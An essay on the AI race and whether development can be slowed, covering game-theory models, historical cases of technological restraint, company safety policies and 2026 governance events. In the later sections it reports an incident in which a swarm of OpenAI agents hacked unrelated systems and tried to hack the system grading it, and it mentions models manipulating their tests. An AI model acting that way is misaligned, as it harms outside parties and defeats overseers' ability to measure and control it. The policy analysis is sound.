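According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge thought that long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure made a technology inflexible. The data centres used to train frontier models have all four features. Collingridge also saw competition between firms or states as an obstacle, because rivals concentrate on improving the technology they already have and stop exploring alternatives. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring those with low fixed costs, but a developer that did this in a close race would risk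 falling behind.

### How the four drivers undo partial remedies

The forces behind the AI race also strengthen each other. A research result leads investors to expect more sales, so they fund a larger training run, which then produces the next result. Only a few companies can afford such runs, and governments come to regard those companies as national assets that they should not slow down.

A proposal by Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, illustrates how this can defeat a slowdown that starts in one place. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree now on warning signs and on which work developers must slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does on its own, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Suppose a model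 at one American laboratory shows such a sign before the two countries reach any agreement.

If the laboratory's scientists refused to train a more powerful successor, managers could hire others or give more of the work to AI agents. The refusal would stop the project only if the scientists were hard to replace or changed their managers' minds. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI, and days later Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Scientists can have influence without stopping work, though the timing does not show that Coxon's resignation persuaded Amodei.

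If one leading AI company stopped improving its models, its customers and investors could move to a rival that continued. To prevent this, the other leading companies would have to stop at about the same time, either because the government ordered it or because antitrust law allowed them to agree to it.

If every leading American company paused, security officials would object that China was continuing. They might accept the pause if it was shorter than the American lead, or if they could see that Chinese developers had stopped too. Wagman points out that Beijing would have the same worry if it restrained its own developers but suspected that American laboratories were advancing in secret.

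An agreement between the two governments could leave out smaller developers and those in other countries. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A developer with an eighth of the leaders' computing power could then catch up three years after the leaders paused. Before then, either the agreement would have to cover such developers or safety research would have to make enough progress for the pause to end.

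If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 24% of the time. But the conditions are linked. An agreement with China would give American security officials less reason to object. Laws implementing the agreement would bind all the large companies, so customers could not switch to a faster-moving rival and managers could not replace scientists to continue the forbidden work. A slowdown is therefore easier to maintain if it begins with governments, although governments may not act until scientists and companies have convinced them of the danger.

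### RAND's model of a race to AGI

In a report for RAND, Abraham and colleagues modelled the choice facing two governments. Each country chooses either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. One of them is sure to develop AGI first, and it receives A while the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both face an expected harm, c, from dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

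If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

before it subtracts the cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 30%, the gain is 16. A cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 20 a stag hunt.

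In this model, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, however severe the possible disaster, because one reckless country is enough to expose both to the full danger. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a second racer adds to the risk, so in their model a state can do better to pause alone if the disaster would be terrible enough.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the cost is 10, each country sticks to one strategy, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Joint restraint is stable if it gives each country about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance of AGI is 50%, it has to give each country 6 more. So when the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma, governments that think AGI is close will find restraint harder.

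The report concludes that coordination requires each government to believe that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, to know that the other believes this too, and to be able to check what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues note that, among other limitations, the model covers only two countries with the same information and omits private firms. The model therefore cannot show whether companies or smaller developers would undo an agreement that both governments wanted.

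### Are the obstacles exaggerated?

Fearon thought it "farfetched" that two states would fail to cooperate in a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk to each other. On this view, a shared fear of losing control of AI could be enough to end the race. Wagman argues that the United States and China do not have to agree about censorship, surveillance or military AI, since neither benefits from AI that escapes human control. History also gives some reason for optimism, since War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

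Fear of disaster can weaken several of the obstacles. In the inspection example, raising the value of an agreement from 5 to 7 made it acceptable. Frightened legislators might also approve a wider range of treaties. But talking settles a stag hunt only if both governments know they are in one. A government that planned to cheat would also say it was afraid and wanted a joint pause, so each side would need evidence such as costly safety measures or open inspections.

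Shared fear may also come only after a serious accident, when restraint has become much harder. Wagman proposes to avoid this by defining the warning signs in advance. But American developers are ahead, so both governments can guess that American models will probably show those signs first. The United States would be unlikely to accept the plan unless a warning sign in either country's models required developers in both countries to slow down.

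## When has restraint on a technology worked before?

Rival countries have tried to limit dangerous technologies before, as the United States and China might with AI. Six well-known attempts between 1922 and 1987 ranged from outright failure to almost complete success.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by calling for a halt and naming the ships each country should scrap. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. The treaty, reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No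 new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, the five powers could not start building any for ten years.

Politicians wanted the treaty more than admirals did. President Harding hoped a success would strengthen his authority over a divided party, the historian Roger Dingman writes for the U.S. Naval Institute. Voters in several countries had also turned against high military spending. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, accepted a smaller fleet partly because of the cost of a larger one, according to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack Japan.

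The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each country told the others the size of every new capital ship and when work on it began and ended. Spies could check much of this, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. American codebreakers also read Japanese cables during the talks, so Hughes had a good idea of what Japan would accept. This reduced the problem of hidden information that Fearon describes.

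For several years the treaty worked well. Navies scrapped ships as it required, and governments cut naval budgets. But navies began to compete in ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A country could build any number of cruisers if each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches, so navies designed cruisers up to those limits. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Japan's Akagi and Kaga later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A limit on the size of AI training runs could similarly push developers towards methods it did not cover.

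A conference in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, but another in London in 1930 succeeded. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the limits for heavy cruisers as 180,000 tons for the United States and 108,400 for Japan, again about 60% of the American limit. Many Japanese officers had insisted on 70%. Six weeks after Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Opponents of the treaty gradually took control of the Japanese navy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a successor because the United States and Britain refused to allow it an equal fleet.

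Dingman argues that the conditions behind the treaties had changed by the 1930s. In the 1920s governments thought spending less on arms would bring prosperity, but in the 1930s building warships created jobs. The United States and Britain also expected to win a race, so they made little effort to prevent one. According to Dingman, historians now generally agree that the treaties improved relations and saved money but did not end naval competition.

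### The atomic bomb, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but its scientists warned that others would soon build them. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel led by David Lilienthal, which included Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The panel doubted that inspections alone would be enough, because enrichment plants have both civilian and military uses. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

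Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It added punishment for violators and barred countries from using their Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then work out the controls.

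Each proposal required one side to trust the other. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. Neither side made its offer easy to believe. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

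The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The commission closed in 1952, three years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study that found the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. People still disagree about whether either government would have accepted a fairer plan. The Baruch Plan did not fail for lack of fear or ambition. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) examines the period from 1944 to 1951 and finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that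 such support is more likely when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is in crisis. It also points out that the world had already seen what atomic bombs did to cities, and that there may not be such a clear warning about future technologies before governments have to act.

### Gene splicing, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and splice them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

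In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, leaders in the new technique, who were giving up their own head start.

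Nobody inspected laboratories, but only a few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other and relied on the same few funders. No one is known to have broken the moratorium. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace it. Lawyers warned them that they could be sued if someone fell ill. The scientists agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous work.

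In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. The next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that it had used an uncertified piece of bacterial DNA while competing to isolate the gene for insulin. It had destroyed the results and started again with approved material. Officials relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards as the feared accidents did not happen. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that commercial interest in biotechnology also contributed to this relaxation.

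The moratorium was easy to accept because it delayed only a small part of each laboratory's work by a few months, and rival laboratories stopped at the same time. Scientists competed intensely for credit, but pausing together put none of them behind. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. A pause might have been much harder to arrange once investors were waiting for a product. The organisers had also left biological weapons off the agenda.

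### Biological weapons, 1972

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought such weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that developing cheap biological weapons would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Britain had proposed a treaty, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work with the same germs for medicine and defence.

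The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States destroyed its stocks, but the Soviet Union was greatly expanding its programme around the time the convention took effect in 1975. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, hid much of the work, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

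In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

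Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade Soviet leaders to apply the new genetics to weapons. He wanted money for molecular biology, which the Soviet Union had neglected, and the armed forces could supply it. Many Soviet officials also wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating, and without inspections the United States could not easily prove otherwise.

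Later attempts to add inspections failed. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss violations and would put companies' trade secrets and US defensive research at risk. Coe and Vaynman describe this dilemma.

### The spread of nuclear weapons, 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain between five states that had nuclear weapons and others that did not. The others promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear materials. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament. This exchange was the model for Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

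In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined in 1991.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains why more countries did not build a bomb. Countries that did not want one were the most likely to sign, so their restraint may reflect what they already preferred. American protection reassured allies such as West Germany and Japan, while American pressure helped end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty also made it easier for a country to give up the option of a bomb, because inspectors could show that its neighbours had done the same.

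In the 1980s, inspectors visited the sites that Iraq, a member, had declared, but missed its secret weapons programme. After they uncovered it in 1991, the agency drew up stronger rules that let it visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the rules.

The nuclear states have done less to keep their side of the bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands more warheads after signing. Their arsenals have shrunk greatly since the late 1980s, but because of separate agreements and the end of the Cold War. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to a dispute over whether to mention Iran's violations. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still strongly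 support the treaty in words but have done too little to carry it out.

### The ozone layer, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Governments later agreed to ban CFCs almost completely by 1996, with more time and financial help for poorer countries.

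The United States had an unusually strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the agreement would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefits to the United States would have been about $1.4 trillion. By this estimate, the country would gain from restraint whatever others did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

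CFC makers resisted limits at first. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 it accepted the need for international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the cost. Regulation created that market, because customers would pay more for substitutes once they could no longer buy cheap CFCs. DuPont also had more money for research than most of its competitors. In March 1988, days after new evidence that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere, it announced it would stop making CFCs.

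Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them. Suppose a country saves 4 units by staying out but would lose 10 if the whole world stopped trading these goods with it. Joining is better once members make up more than 40% of its market, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to act alone.

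Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped producing about 98% of the substances it controls. Countries report their own production, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they noticed that concentrations of one CFC were falling too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Those emissions fell sharply after China took action against illegal producers.

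### The six cases compared

The table below gives a rough judgement of how strong each driver was when the attempt began. For weapons, market concentration means how few states could compete.

| Technology | Scientific momentum | Profit | Market concentration | National security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Moderate | Moderate | **Strong** | **Strong** | Held for almost 15 years, but competition moved to other ships |
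| Atomic bomb, 1946 | **Strong** | Weak | **Strong** | **Strong** | Failed |
| Gene splicing | **Strong** | Weak | Weak | Weak | Pause held until safety rules replaced it |
| Biological weapons | **Strong** | Weak | Moderate | Weak in the US, **strong** in the Soviet Union | The US stopped but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Weak | Weak | Weak | **Strong** for some states, weaker for those with protection | Few new nuclear states, but little disarmament under the treaty |
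| CFCs | Weak | Moderate, then changed by substitutes and trade rules | **Strong** | Weak | Almost complete success |

Restraint worked most clearly on gene splicing and CFCs, where national security mattered little. Countries with strong security fears still limited their battleships for almost 15 years, but the limits ended when Japan decided they no longer served its security. The United States gave up biological weapons because it thought they had little military value, while the Soviet Union disagreed and kept developing them.

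Scientific momentum was strong in one case where restraint worked and one where it failed, so it did not decide the outcome by itself. Market concentration didn't either. A few companies made most CFCs and a few states could build atomic bombs, but only the companies stopped.

None of the six attempts began when profit was a strong driver, whereas all four drivers are strong in AI. The table therefore cannot show whether restraint could survive commercial pressure as great as that on AI companies. CFCs are the closest case, but they brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI for nearly all of their revenue.

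Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of the four drivers from those of other factors, such as how easily rivals could check compliance. Rivals could count battleships and measure CFCs in the air, but they could not see inside a Soviet laboratory. That difference may explain as much about the outcomes as any factor in the table.

### Technologies that nobody built

Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it is because people remember the weapons that states built, while a project dropped early may leave only a file in an archive. Famous treaties are therefore not a fair sample of attempts at restraint. His examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Nobody built the bomb that Edward Teller proposed either, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful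 as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

These examples can also make restraint look more common than it is. Governments may drop a weapon because it is useless or too expensive, and the surviving records do not always show which reason mattered most. For instance, a bomb far larger than any target would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy every major city.

The research group AI Impacts tries to exclude such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up.

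| Technology | Estimated value given up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings |
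| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards risk more blame for harm in a trial than for delay |

The sums are large, but most of the benefit would have gone to the public. No company could have collected trillions of dollars for cooling the planet, so companies had less incentive to try than the sums suggest. AI developers can charge for what they build, which makes the temptation much harder to resist. The group also finds cases by brainstorming and asking other people, so its list is evidence that restraint happens, but not of how often. The group names 11 other plausible cases, including CFCs, that it has not investigated.

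Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a list of valuable technologies to argue that restraint is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against a dangerous type of streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though countries never formally agreed to avoid it. Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as powerful as people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

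Forecasters can be wrong about which technologies are inevitable. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls that between 1997 and 2002 WIRED magazine regularly told its readers that human cloning was coming and they should get used to it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reply that restraint was easy in such cases. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did nearly the same job. Cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They think restraint should be tested on technologies that quickly give their owners something they cannot get any other way, such as nuclear weapons. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate jobs, so it has an interest in the view that nobody can stop AI.

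Nuclear weapons only partly support the argument that restraint can work. Nobody prevented the first bombs, but most countries that could have built them since then have not. But many of those countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, which gave them some of the benefit without having to build their own. A country that gave up advanced AI would need a similar substitute, such as secure access to an ally's models.

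A commenter on Grace's later post, *We can prevent progress*, accepts that people have stopped or delayed some technologies but thinks AI combines three difficulties that none of her cases shares. The danger is hard to demonstrate to ordinary people, preventing superintelligence would have large economic costs, and many countries would have to act together quickly. Another commenter replied that the first difficulty is shrinking as AI becomes more capable and its dangers more obvious. In 2026, AI agents have misbehaved in ways that made the news, which supports that reply. The year's events have done little to remove the other two difficulties.

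The two sides disagree less about delay than about permanent bans. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and Grace thinks that slowing AI considerably would generally be enough. Whether a delay helps depends on how people use it. One critic of her later post shares the common worry that restrictions would also slow safety research. In 1974 the biologists avoided that problem by stopping only the experiments that worried them, so they could still develop the weakened bacteria that made it safer to start again.

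## Can AI companies and their home governments slow development on their own?

The biologists promised in 1974 to stop particular experiments, and they did. AI companies have usually promised to hold back later if certain conditions arise, and have kept the right to decide whether they have.

### The OpenAI charter and the 2023 letter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 when OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory, warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It said OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

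OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. A company that kept this promise would have no reason to cut back on safety to overtake a careful leader. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and saying yes would mean giving up the chance to build AGI first. The charter also assumes a single rival. If OpenAI stopped work to help Anthropic, both would still be racing Google. OpenAI has never invoked the clause for any competitor.

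In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it. None of the leading laboratories agreed to the pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July. The letter's organiser, Max Tegmark, had not expected it to stop the laboratories. Six months after it was published, he told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

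The letter's limit was also hard to apply, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so other companies could not tell exactly where the limit lay. Amodei objects that researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are worth studying. But a pause would have cost far less in 2023, because companies had not yet ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

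### Safety frameworks with a way out

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, loosely based on the safety levels that biology laboratories use. The company would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model reached a given level, Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards, or pause training if it could not do so in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

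Companies then began to make their promises depend on what their rivals did. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI put a similar clause in the main text of its Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, and check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

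A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, strict safeguards on another's may inconvenience honest customers without stopping many attackers. The clause could even deter carelessness, because a company that cut its safeguards would lose its advantage when OpenAI did the same. But it would deter only developers with something to lose. A small developer of open-weight models could trigger the clause without caring how OpenAI responded, and if OpenAI then cut its safeguards, other companies could use that to justify cutting theirs.

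In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It promised regular public reports on risk, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

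This is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt who expects the others to hunt rabbits, and it may well be correct. But it led Anthropic to withdraw the best-known unilateral promise to pause after less than two and a half years, before the company had ever had to keep it. The new condition is also easy to avoid when the leading companies are closely matched, since each can believe that another is ahead.

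### Employees ask for a brake

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer some versions only to restricted groups. A home government can therefore act within days, and without a new law, to stop a company from selling a model. But these orders restricted who could use the models and did not stop either company from developing the next ones.

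On 28 July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research done by AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of development. The signatories, who later numbered 1,324 according to Willison, included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company.

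The employees wanted a way to slow AI development, but were not yet asking for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, stresses this difference, which probably made the statement easier to sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such knowledge matters a great deal in a stag hunt, where each party benefits from cooperating only if the others do too. That week Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that no laboratory could realistically do so alone.

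### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind since the summer. The first was that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less serious incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

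He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify that everyone is complying.

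Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Support from rival chief executives is encouraging, but it was easy to give because agreeing did not require any of them to slow down.

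### What the White House accord asked for

The Trump administration's answer came on 29 September, when the president and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

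1. Internal controls track each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

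Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. The design is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes the previous one missed. But it doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models, so a company could pass all four checks and still start training its next model as soon as it had chips available.

The accord imposed no new legal requirements, although the signatories acknowledged that governments might later turn parts of it into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang signed the accord two weeks after opposing Amodei's call for a slowdown, which suggests that it required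 little of the companies.

On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the second layer would have helped little at OpenAI that year, because its managers already had the warnings and were unwilling to act on them.

### Outsiders with desks in the building

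Independent evaluation is the part of Amodei's plan that has advanced furthest. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI followed with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

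An agreement to slow down would need something like these evaluators, but Karpf doubts that they will work without the force of law. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one whose matching salary is funded by Anthropic's investors will depend on those investors. Karpf thinks the relationship would resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts.

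METR has openly questioned Anthropic's view of its own models and disclosed that the company removed evidence from a report, so it has not behaved like a captured auditor so far. But that disclosure also supports Karpf's argument, because METR could complain about the missing evidence but could not publish it. An evaluator also cannot stop a training run. It can only reveal that a company has broken a promise, and somebody else has to penalize the company.

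### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases and internal training. Evaluators would have a legal right of access. Models that reached certain levels of capability would need matching improvements in safety and security before training or deployment could continue.

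The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The more AI contributes to research, the longer the resulting delay. Suppose a new model would make researchers 20% faster than the old one. Waiting 75 days to use it would leave them 12.5 days behind where they would have been. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait would leave them 37.5 days behind.

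Anthropic also took several steps immediately. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Parekh reports that the pause will last until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

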